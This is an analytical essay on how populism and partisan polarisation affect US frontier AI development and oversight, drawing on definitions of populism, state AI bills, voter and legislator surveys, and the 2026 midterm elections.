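# How populism and political polarisation affect frontier AI development and its oversight

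## What populism, polarisation and AI oversight mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some bills define it by the computation used to train a model, for example more than 10^26 operations. Oversight means the rules, testing, reporting, audits and enforcement that people outside a company use to check its AI development. Politicians can make frontier models easier or harder to build, and they decide who checks them and how strictly.

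Most frontier AI companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their main foreign competitors are Chinese. As of December 2026, a Republican president, Donald Trump, runs the federal agencies that deal with AI companies. From January 2027 he will face Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

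People often blame populism or polarisation for what happens to AI policy, but both words are used loosely in everyday speech. If "populist" covers anything Trump does and "polarised" covers any vote on which the parties differ, then both are always present and explain little.

### Three definitions of populism

The most widely shared definition of populism comes from the political scientist Cas Mudde, who treats it as a set of ideas. *Good to Know* (Kustov and Dai, 2025) breaks this set into three ideas. Populists believe that legitimacy comes only from "the people", whom they imagine as united and good. They also believe that the people have one general will, so other views of the common good are not legitimate rivals to it. Finally, they believe that the elite is corrupt, not just mistaken.

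Mudde calls populism a "thin" ideology because it contains no programme for taxes, trade or technology, so populists have to take one from another ideology. Hugo Chávez, president of Venezuela from 1999 to 2013, combined it with socialism, while the right-wing party Alternative for Germany combines it with nationalism and opposition to immigration. Kustov and Dai point out that a tax on the rich is populist only when a politician presents it as the good people's fight against a rotten establishment. Likewise, a councillor who calls for a ban on new data centres is talking like a populist if the reason given is that "the billionaires" are robbing "us", but not if it is the water supply.

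In *The Populist Threat to Democracy*, Kurt Weyland (2024), a political scientist at the University of Texas, defines populism as a strategy for winning and using power, rather than by what leaders say. A populist leader dominates his own movement and appeals directly to a large and mostly unorganised following, bypassing parties and institutions. Chávez, with his hours of live television, fits this definition, and so does Viktor Orbán in Hungary, on the right. Chávez's chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, does not, because he has no charisma. Nor does Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua, who returned to office through a disciplined party and its patronage.

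Weyland objects partly to how populism is measured. Researchers who define populism as a set of ideas usually look for it in speeches, and he argues that their most rigorous procedure misses leaders whom almost all regional specialists call populist, such as Carlos Menem in Argentina and Álvaro Uribe in Colombia. His own definition, which treats populism as a leader's personal strategy, is hard to apply to Alternative for Germany, which has changed leaders several times but kept the same rhetoric. *Is Populism a Political Strategy?* rejects the whole strategic approach as unfit for analysing populism. Still, Weyland's definition is especially useful for studying government because it yields predictions. He expects populists in office to prefer loyalists to experts, interfere in agencies, announce bold measures without much preparation and avoid alliances with anyone who has independent power.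 Researchers can check each prediction against how an administration treated the people who test AI models.

In *The Wrong Way to Think about Populism*, published by the Social Science Research Council, a US research body, the Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller defines populists by their claim that they alone represent the "real people". This claim implies that every other contender for power is illegitimate and that citizens who disagree may not belong to the people at all. Müller notes that when Nigel Farage called the Brexit vote a "victory for real people", Farage implied that the 48 percent on the other side were not quite real. His examples are Farage and Trump on the right, and Chávez and Maduro on the left. In his view, attacking elites is not enough to make someone a populist, since keeping an eye on the powerful is an ordinary part of democracy.

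### Disputes over the label

All three definitions cover Chávez, but they differ on other cases. Müller counts Maduro as a populist, while Weyland does not. Weyland treats the Spanish left-wing party Podemos as a populist movement that a dominant leader took over, but Müller, in Carnegie Council's *What is Populism*, leaves it out because it makes no claim to exclusive moral representation. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser concede that their own definition is "far from hegemonic", though they think it clear enough to answer the charge that "populist" is only a word for denouncing opponents.

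The American case that matters most for AI is Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. *Liberal Democracy in the United States* classes him and the Occupy Wall Street protests as left-leaning populism. Müller disagrees. In an interview with Thakkar shortly after Trump's second inauguration, he said that Sanders "has never said that somebody working on Wall Street is not a real American". There is a similar doubt about anti-AI populism, the view that AI is a project of a wealthy elite imposed on an unwilling public. This view clearly sets the people against an elite, but a voter can hold it without believing that people who like chatbots are not real Americans. Under Müller's definition, that voter is only a critic of concentrated power.

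Few scholars doubt that Trump's first campaign was populist. Özbey (2026), in *From the People vs. the Elite to Everyone as the Enemy*, argues that his second term has kept the antagonism but lost most of what made it populist. The enemies now include allied governments, international institutions and former friends, so they no longer form a single elite. Scandals around the president and his circle have eroded the moral contrast with the establishment. "The people" have also split, with Trump quarrelling publicly with people as close to him as Elon Musk and Marjorie Taylor Greene. The New Republic's *Donald Trump Is a Fake Populist* argues that Trump dropped nearly all of his populism after his first victory and now talks about his own fight with elites rather than his voters' troubles.

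Müller was less ready to retire the word. In the same interview with Thakkar he still heard the claim that whoever disagrees with Trump is an enemy of the people. Weyland's definition would also keep Trump in, since it turns on how a leader holds and uses power and Özbey's objections are mostly about representation. (Weyland was writing before the second term.)

Whether an AI policy is populist depends on the definition, so it is safest to say which part of populism is at work. The most useful working definition for AI policy combines Mudde's contrast between the virtuous people and the corrupt elite with the claim to speak for the people. Weyland's leader-centred account is better suited to questions about how a president runs agencies or deals with companies. Under either definition, an AI policy is not populist just because Trump signed it.

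### Two kinds of polarisation

Issue polarisation is how far apart parties, or their supporters, are in what they want on a given question. To measure it among voters, researchers ask people to place themselves on a scale, say from 1 (no government rules for AI) to 7 (very strict rules), and subtract one party's average from the other's. For legislators, researchers can use voting records to estimate each member's position from who votes with whom. This works well for taxes but badly for a new subject on which Congress has held few votes. Even a long record partly reflects party discipline and what the leadership allowed to reach the floor.

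Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, regardless of how much the two sides disagree on policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. For example, if a respondent rates her own party 75 and the other party 20, her gap is 55. A country's score is the average gap across all partisans.

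The gap alone doesn't show how warmly she feels towards each party. If she later gives her own party 65 and the other 10, the gap is still 55, but she has cooled towards both, so both ratings are worth looking at. The wording of the question also matters. Someone who rates "the Democratic Party" at 20 may be thinking of its politicians and still get on well with her Democratic neighbours, so some surveys instead ask how people would feel if their child married a supporter of the other party.

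These two quantities can move separately, which may be the most important thing about them for AI. Suppose the respondent with the gap of 55 favours outside audits of AI companies, and so do most supporters of the party she dislikes. Issue polarisation on audits is then close to zero. If that party's leader now proposes audits and she turns against them, she is reacting to the sponsor rather than to audits themselves. An experiment can detect this by showing people the same proposal, randomly varying which party sponsors it, and measuring how much support changes.

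Populism and polarisation also reinforce each other. Weyland argues that populist leaders deliberately pick fights because a common enemy holds together followers who lack a strong organisation. A polarised electorate can also put a populist in office without being populist itself. Müller attributes the 2016 election result more to partisanship than to populism, because 90 percent of self-identified Republicans voted for Trump even though many told pollsters that they had deep doubts about him.

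### What politics can reach

Oversight of frontier AI has six parts that politicians can strengthen, weaken or leave unused.

- Rules are the laws, regulations and executive orders that tell developers what to do. A president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a law takes Congress.
- Testing bodies are government teams that examine models for dangerous abilities. The federal one is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and like any agency it depends on its budget, its staff and whoever runs it.
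- Incident reporting is a duty to tell the authorities when a model has caused serious harm or come close.
- Audits are checks by outsiders on whether a company does what it has promised or what the law requires.
- Enforcement covers investigations, fines, court orders and, if the law provides for it, the power to stop a release.
- International commitments are what governments promise each other about testing, sharing information or restraint.

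Several of these are still proposals in the United States. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would require incident reporting and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. They also cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was redrafting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

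Enforcement is the easiest part of oversight to overlook, because it can change without a new rule or a legislative vote. Export controls on advanced chips are an example. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

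### Four rival explanations

An effect on AI development or oversight can be attributed to populism or polarisation only if no other explanation accounts for it equally well. The recurring alternatives are ordinary deregulation, industry lobbying, rivalry with China and safety incidents.

Ordinary deregulation is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for a Republican administration. Conservative governments cut business rules long before anyone called them populist, so one would expect almost any Republican president to repeal an AI rule. Evidence for populism would have to be an action that a conventional deregulator has no reason to take, such as driving out technical staff whom companies find useful or punishing a particular company for disloyalty.

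If lobbying drives policy, policy should follow the interests of the firms with the best access. Lobbying is easy to confuse with populism when rich men are allied with a populist president. When Thakkar asked Müller about the technology executives around Trump, Müller called the alliance a relatively contingent coalition and saw no value in making oligarchy part of the concept of populism. A favour to a company should be attributed to populism only if there is evidence that the claim to speak for the people played a part in it.

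Rivalry with China should push both parties towards faster building at home and tighter export controls. Safety incidents should lead to demands for stricter rules whichever party is in power. Under polarisation, politicians should instead switch sides on the same proposal when its sponsor changes.

Nvidia's sales to China illustrate the test. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with the president. One could argue, following Weyland, that a government built around one man is easier to lobby because only he has to be persuaded. That may well be right, but the decision should be attributed to lobbying unless there is evidence that the same campaign would have failed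 with a president who left such licences to his officials.

By November 2026, after a security scandal at Nvidia, the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported putting new chip restrictions into the annual defence bill. Rivalry with China and the scandal explain their agreement, which polarisation would have made less likely.

Showing that a populist holds office is also not enough. Weyland examined forty populist governments and found that the leader destroyed democracy in seven. Whether democracy survived depended mostly on how weak the institutions were and whether a crisis or a windfall had given the leader overwhelming support. AI oversight is younger than most of the institutions he studied, and much of it rests on executive orders and voluntary promises, so a leader may need far less support to undo it. A president who is not a populist could also undo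 it, so the test has to allow for that too.

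## How AI became a party issue, and where it has not

Polarisation can shape AI policy only once the parties have taken sides on AI, and for several years they hadn't. As late as 2024, House leaders appointed an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. In *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, Democratic member Don Beyer recalls that all 24 backed the task force's recommendations and that "it was a really fun experience".

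Where the parties' voters did differ, they differed in the opposite direction from today. Pew Research Center surveys show that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Technology companies also had better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans in the 2010s, according to The Harris Poll. By 2026, Republicans thought better of the companies than Democrats did. On many safety rules, though, voters in both parties still want much the same thing.

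### Four triggers

State legislators know where their party stands on taxes, but in 2019 they had no party position on AI to guide them, so they had to judge an AI bill by whatever it resembled. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *Policy & Internet*, 2026) identifies four features of a bill that can lead legislators to react along party lines.

The first trigger is how the problem is defined. A sponsor can present a hiring algorithm as a black box that nobody can inspect, which is a new complaint not tied to either party, or as a cause of racial discrimination, which is a subject the parties already fight over. The second is the choice of policy tool. Both parties can accept a duty to notify job applicants, but a new regulator raises the question of how big government should be. The third is which stakeholders testify. Legislators from both parties will listen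 to a computer scientist, but when civil rights groups testify against trade associations, each party can see which side to take. The last is the existing policy field, or "subsystem", in which the bill is placed, such as policing, insurance or education. Each field has its own lobbyists and recurring disputes, which carry over to the AI bill.

AI fits into many policy fields, so a bill's promoters have some choice over which field to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, as distinct from the older term "venue shopping", which means picking the friendliest institution, such as a court instead of a committee. For example, promoters can present limits on facial recognition as a policing bill or as a bill about schools and privacy, and they may win different votes each way.

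### How a bill in Idaho lost its party label

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on algorithms for pretrial risk assessment. These programs estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, and judges can use the estimate in place of cash bail. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, wanted the tools open to public inspection and proven free of bias.

At the committee hearing, his supporters argued that the algorithms let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen denied that the bias existed. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys objected that the bail system already treated poor defendants unfairly, and that the bill would block a reform of it because of a theoretical worry.

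Chaney and his allies then turned to secrecy. Chaney said nobody could tell how much weight a program gave to each factor, and "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over algorithms in the state's Medicaid programme. The testimony moved the discussion from crime to the government's use of software in general, and interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The bill narrowly passed the committee. Chaney agreed to an amendment that removed the requirement to prove freedom from bias, and the legislature passed the rest unanimously, with no exception for trade secrets.

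The Idaho case illustrates the theory well, but lobbying also explains part of it. One of the bill's main drafters was Jeff Clayton, director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers. Its members lose business when judges release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to make the algorithms harder to sell. Jacobson and colleagues make this point and argue that established industries threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation. Republicans also dominated the Idaho legislature, so the bill didn't need many Democratic votes. The bail industry probably explains why the bill existed, and the change of argument probably explains why it went from a narrow committee vote to a unanimous one.

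The two Colorado cases count against the idea that strict tools always drive Republicans away. In 2021 the state passed a mild law that required insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination and report the results, but included no enforcement. The vote still followed party lines. Fourteen witnesses from insurance and business opposed the bill or demanded radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. A year later Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, a much stronger measure, and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics spoke or wrote in its favour. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and a representative of the police chiefs encouraged a pause. Who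 testified, and whether the business users of the technology were united, seems to have mattered more than how strict the measure was.

In Illinois, cross-party agreement on regulating AI in hiring weakened between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, members of both parties voted to require employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. In 2021, legislators added a requirement that some employers report the race of applicants and hires. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the change as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the first agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted the mild law as a first step, and Republicans as a way to prevent further regulation.

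### What the legislators answered

To see whether these cases were typical, the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about what the government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was 31 percentage points lower among Republicans.

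The answers about particular uses fit the idea that the parties divide over AI where they already disagreed about the underlying issue. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, against 18 percent of Republicans. The figures were 65 and 29 percent for autonomous weapons, and 28 and 31 percent for self-driving cars, which the parties had not fought over. The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. The main pattern, which accounted for 54 percent of the variation, ranged from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and had little to do with party.

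About 2 percent of those invited took part, and they may have cared about AI more than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas answered. The sample is also too small to show that the parties agree. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a real gap of 15 points could look like chance, so "no significant difference" rules out only a very large one.

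Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that the case studies are biased because they cover only bills that became law. Bills that party conflict killed are missing, which would make early AI politics look more harmonious than it was. The four cases also differed in state, subject, majority and lobbyists, so it is impossible to say how much each trigger contributed. The theory is a good guide to where party conflict may start, but it was built on cases involving courts, insurers and employers. None of the five bills dealt with the training or release of frontier models, and all of them predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

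### What voters think

Recent surveys of voters seem to contradict each other on whether views of AI differ by party, but comparing their questions resolves most of the contradiction. Anderson and Bishop reported no party gap in worry about AI. Axios (2026) reported that Republicans were embracing AI while Democrats grew sceptical. A month later the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, titled a chapter of its survey report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) "Partisan differences are negligible".

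| Survey | Sample | What people were asked | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 5,023 adults, recruited at random | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | More concerned than excited about the growth of AI | 52% | 61% |
| Axios, April–May 2026 | Two samples of about 2,000 adults | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 44% | 35% |
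| Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 3,605 adults, recruited at random | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | As above | Prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation | 77% | 82% |

These questions measure different attitudes. A Republican and a Democrat might be equally worried about AI and both want strict safety tests, but the Republican admires the companies that build it and trusts Trump's government to oversee them, while the Democrat trusts neither. A survey of people like these two would show a large party gap on OpenAI and none on safety tests.

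The Harris pollsters found roughly this about companies. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by early 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. It also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The 44 and 35 percent in the table are the shares of people whose opinion improved, not the shares who like AI. A Fox News poll measured that more directly and found that 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

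Trust in government depends heavily on who is governing. When Pew asked its question, two months after Trump's return to office, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54 percent) than trusted the United States. Their trust in the EU suggests that they did not object to regulation itself. If a Democrat wins the presidency, the two parties' answers about the United States would probably converge or even reverse.

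The parties look most alike in their support for particular rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84 and 83 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Some of this agreement was easy to get because of how the questions were worded. They mentioned no drawbacks to an off switch, and the "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which is not how most opponents of a bill would put their case. The figures also vary between polls. In June the institute found support for a formal review of advanced models at 64 percent among Democrats and 66 percent among Republicans, but Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes an institute poll with a very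 similar question in which the figures were 76 and 64 percent. A gap that shifts from 2 points higher among Republicans to 12 points higher among Democrats isn't strong evidence for agreement or for division, but majorities of both parties supported a review in both polls.

The institute also understates the largest gap between the parties in its own results. It reports that the largest was on export controls, which Republicans were 11 points more likely to support. But when it asked voters to choose between a local data centre with no AI rules and no data centre at all, 63 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans chose no data centre, a gap of 14 points. The institute adds that 72 and 76 percent "accept" a data centre with guardrails, but those figures appear to come from a question whose only other option was a data centre without guardrails. When voters could also choose no data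 centre, 47 percent of all voters chose the one with guardrails.

Foreign policy also divides voters by party. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In the same poll, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. Jacobson and colleagues would predict this pattern, since Americans were arguing about working with other governments long before AI came up.

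Jobs may become the next partisan AI issue. The gap on automation was modest among the state legislators surveyed in 2021, when 30 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans saw more risk than benefit. By 2026, according to Axios, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which voters already divided by party over how to respond to job losses, which is unsurprising since the parties have long disagreed about welfare and retraining.

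### Did voters follow their leaders?

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what supporters should think on an issue they haven't thought much about. Trump has embraced AI loudly, but the dates only partly support crediting him with the change in opinion.

Democrats' concern rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Most of the rise came while Joe Biden was president, and the arrival of ChatGPT is a more likely cause than anything Trump did. Republicans provide better evidence that party leaders influence opinion on AI, because their concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, when Trump won the presidency and began supporting the AI industry. But people often worry less about national problems when their own party is in power, and that would produce the same fall without any message about AI.

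Company reputations also suggest that voters are reacting to more than the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, so the technology alone should make the two companies about equally divisive. But Axios reports a party gap of only 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is a single comparison, and there are good reasons to treat it with caution.

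About 325 people rated each company, so each party's score may be based on 150 answers or fewer. The interviews also ran from mid-February to early March 2026, and many people may have answered before hearing of the quarrel.

An experiment that randomly varies a proposal's sponsor could separate these explanations. Survey trends can't, because too much else changed in the same years.

Party cues may influence voters less on AI than on older issues. Voters in a Fox News poll were almost evenly split on which party would handle AI better, so neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. Party leaders also contradict their own colleagues. Republican voters hear one view of AI from Trump and another from Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who has become one of the industry's loudest critics.

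### Congress, topic by topic

Politicians have split along party lines over AI more than voters have, though counts differ on how far. For a NOTUS article, Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills from 256 members of Congress and labelled each member positive, critical or mixed on AI. She labelled nearly 70 percent of the Republicans positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats critical, and fewer than 15 percent of either party took the opposite view. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told her that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress".

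Newsweek's journalists reached a different result with a scorecard that rates members from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five topics, using votes, sponsored bills and public statements. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages are close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but that on data centres Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's reporting, gives national security averages of 3.9 for Democrats and 4.4 for Republicans, which are a little too far apart to call close, but the gap on data centres is more than three times as large.

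The two counts may disagree because Mathur gave each member a single label, which mixes views on data centres with views on safety. She says she would probably have classed a senator as positive for wanting faster permits for AI infrastructure. Her method, which she calls subjective, is also sensitive to how politicians want to look. When she emailed members to check her labels, the offices of Democrats she had marked as critical protested that their views were more nuanced, and she ended up with a dozen fewer critics. Newsweek's averages have a different weakness, since two parties can have the same average even if one has many members at both extremes.

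There is little evidence of a party split over frontier models. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes an attempt to use language models to score statements by every member of Congress, including how seriously each took the prospect of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Few members took it seriously in public, and those who did were not concentrated in either party, though the author warns that the scores are noisy. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that members of both parties back bills to make frontier developers adopt a risk management framework.

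Even on data centres, views cross party lines more than the averages show. When Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York, proposed a national moratorium in March 2026, Sanders attacked "Big Tech oligarchs", language close to that of anti-AI populism. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he refused to help hand China the lead in AI. Another Democrat, Mark Warner, dismissed the proposal as "idiocy", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

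Hawley took the opposite position. In February 2026 he joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on a bill to make data centres supply their own power. In November, after Republicans lost seats in swing states and in some of their safest states, he urged his Senate colleagues to act before their majority ended. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists a moratorium on data centres among his demands.

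## Anger at AI as an electoral force

Hawley and Sanders disagree about most of politics, but both describe AI as something that a rich few are doing to everyone else. The writer Jasmine Sun defined this view, anti-AI populism, in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, April 2026). The people she calls AI populists believe that billionaires want AI so they can lay people off and surveil them. Their view depends little on whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are safe, so a company is unlikely to win them over with a better product.

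Politicians attach this view to programmes they already had, as one would expect if populism is a thin ideology. Sun argues that Sanders treats AI as a new reason to tax billionaires and introduce public health insurance for everyone. On the right, Hawley says that AI is "against the working man" and serves "to install a rich and powerful elite" (quoted in Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacks technology billionaires in similar terms on his podcast.

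In spring 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and days later two other people shot at his door. That same spring, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre.

### Jobs or distrust

One explanation for the anger is economic. Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap*, which Sun quotes, that people judge a new technology by what it does to their incomes. The telescope let astronomers do something new and threatened few jobs, while the power loom did the work of hand-loom weavers, who resisted it. If Frey is right, people whose work AI can do should be the angriest.

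There is some evidence that automation changes votes. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, found that people in 13 western European countries were more likely to support radical right parties if their estimated exposure to industrial robots was higher. But those parties campaigned mainly on immigration and the nation, not on robots. Automation may therefore turn people against the political establishment without making them hostile to the technology.

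American opinion fits the economic account only partly, because most people who dislike AI do not expect it to take their job soon. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that had already warned against preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. They found that 71 percent of voters saw AI as a big threat or as concerning, but only 27 percent were fairly or very worried about losing their own job to it within two years. Voters without a college degree worried more, as Frey would predict.

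They may have had other costs in mind, such as electricity. In a June poll by Reuters (2026) and Ipsos, 77 percent of Americans worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. Frey's argument could cover higher bills, since they also reduce what people can spend. But if every cost counts as a threat to income, the argument can explain almost any complaint and becomes hard to test.

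The rival explanation is distrust of technology companies. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, links the anger to years of bad experience with social media (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He adds that AI executives made matters worse by publicly warning of job losses and other dangers.

TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports the reasons opponents of data centres gave in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena University. Water or the environment was mentioned by 32 percent, local communities and resources by 21 percent, a general distrust or dislike of AI by 18 percent, and local economies and jobs by 9 percent. This favours distrust over jobs as an explanation for the anger, but less strongly than it seems, because people who fear losing their jobs to a chatbot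 may not blame a data centre. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of voters under 30 opposed data centres, compared with 53 percent of those over 65. This gap fits either explanation, since young people may worry more about jobs because they have most of their working lives ahead of them, or may distrust AI more because they grew up with social media.

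Most of these reasons are not populist. The closest thing to a measure of anti-AI populism comes from Toscano and Stone, who showed voters Hawley's statement without his name and found that 44 percent agreed with it. Thirty-two percent agreed with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that its builders must cultivate moral discernment. Hawley's statement makes several claims at once, about work, elites and American ideals, so some of the 44 percent may have agreed with only part of it.

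### What voters say they would do

The same survey contained an experiment on whether a candidate's position on AI changes votes. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one position held by either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district. They chose the candidate's party at random, and also the position, which was one of three:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
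- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres.

Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The candidate's net score in each group is the percentage who said "more likely" minus the percentage who said "less likely".

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Democratic-leaning voters turned against candidates who supported preemption or faster permits, while Republican-leaning voters were mixed on both. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters reacted strongly against Republican candidates who supported preemption, but in the most Democratic states they preferred such candidates.

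This last finding is less secure than the one about liability. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way after noticing that Republicans in the states they had studied closely differed from Republicans elsewhere. The analysis also divides respondents into 36 combinations of the candidate's party and position, the respondent's own political side and their group of states. An even spread would put about 170 people in each, but there would be fewer in Democratic states because five of the six states with extra interviews were Republican.

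Random assignment makes it fair to compare positions, but it doesn't make the size of the shifts realistic. The question draws attention to a single issue, whereas a voter in a real election also thinks about the economy, the candidates and above all their parties. Respondents can also say "less likely" without having to act on it. A Trump voter can dislike a Republican's position on preemption and still vote for him because the alternative is a Democrat. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking the reported shifts "with a grain of salt".

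CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates in November. Polarisation probably limits the electoral force of anger at AI, since voters who dislike the other party won't readily switch to it over a data centre. In local ballot measures, where voters could reject data centres without choosing a party, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Mills reports that Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in those votes.

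### Did AI decide the midterms?

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress after they and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won after accusing Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". These victories do not by themselves show that AI decided the election.

Polls give mixed evidence of how much AI matters to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres either crucial to their vote for Congress (23 percent) or a major factor in it (33 percent), as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But in the September Times/Siena poll, only 11 of more than 1,500 voters, or less than 1 percent, named them as the most important issue. Nate Cohn of the Times discusses this result in El País (Uruguay)'s *La influencia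 de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*.

Both figures can be right because the exit poll let voters call any number of issues major, while the Times/Siena question allowed only one answer. A voter who cares about grocery prices, the future of democracy and the data centre near her home may call all three major factors, but if she has to pick one, she will probably pick prices. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) shows how common it is to care about several issues, with eight each rated "very important" by more than half of voters. AI was very important to 44 percent, which put it eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 percent.

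The polls were also taken at different times, but that can't explain much of the difference. Cohn notes that AI safety became a much bigger political issue in the ten days after the Times finished writing its questions. But in a webinar that Mills describes, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI also came last in polling after the election, at 1 percent.

Neither question can show whether AI changed the result. A lifelong Democrat may call data centres crucial but would have voted Democratic anyway. Cato Institute (2026) notes that voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who gave AI this much weight leaned towards the Democratic candidates. But Democratic voters were already more likely to care about it, by 54 to 34 percent in the Pew Research Center survey. However, an issue that almost nobody ranks first can still decide a close race if it changes how one voter in a hundred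 votes. Data centres may also have affected votes indirectly, by giving Democrats an example to use when talking about electricity bills or corruption.

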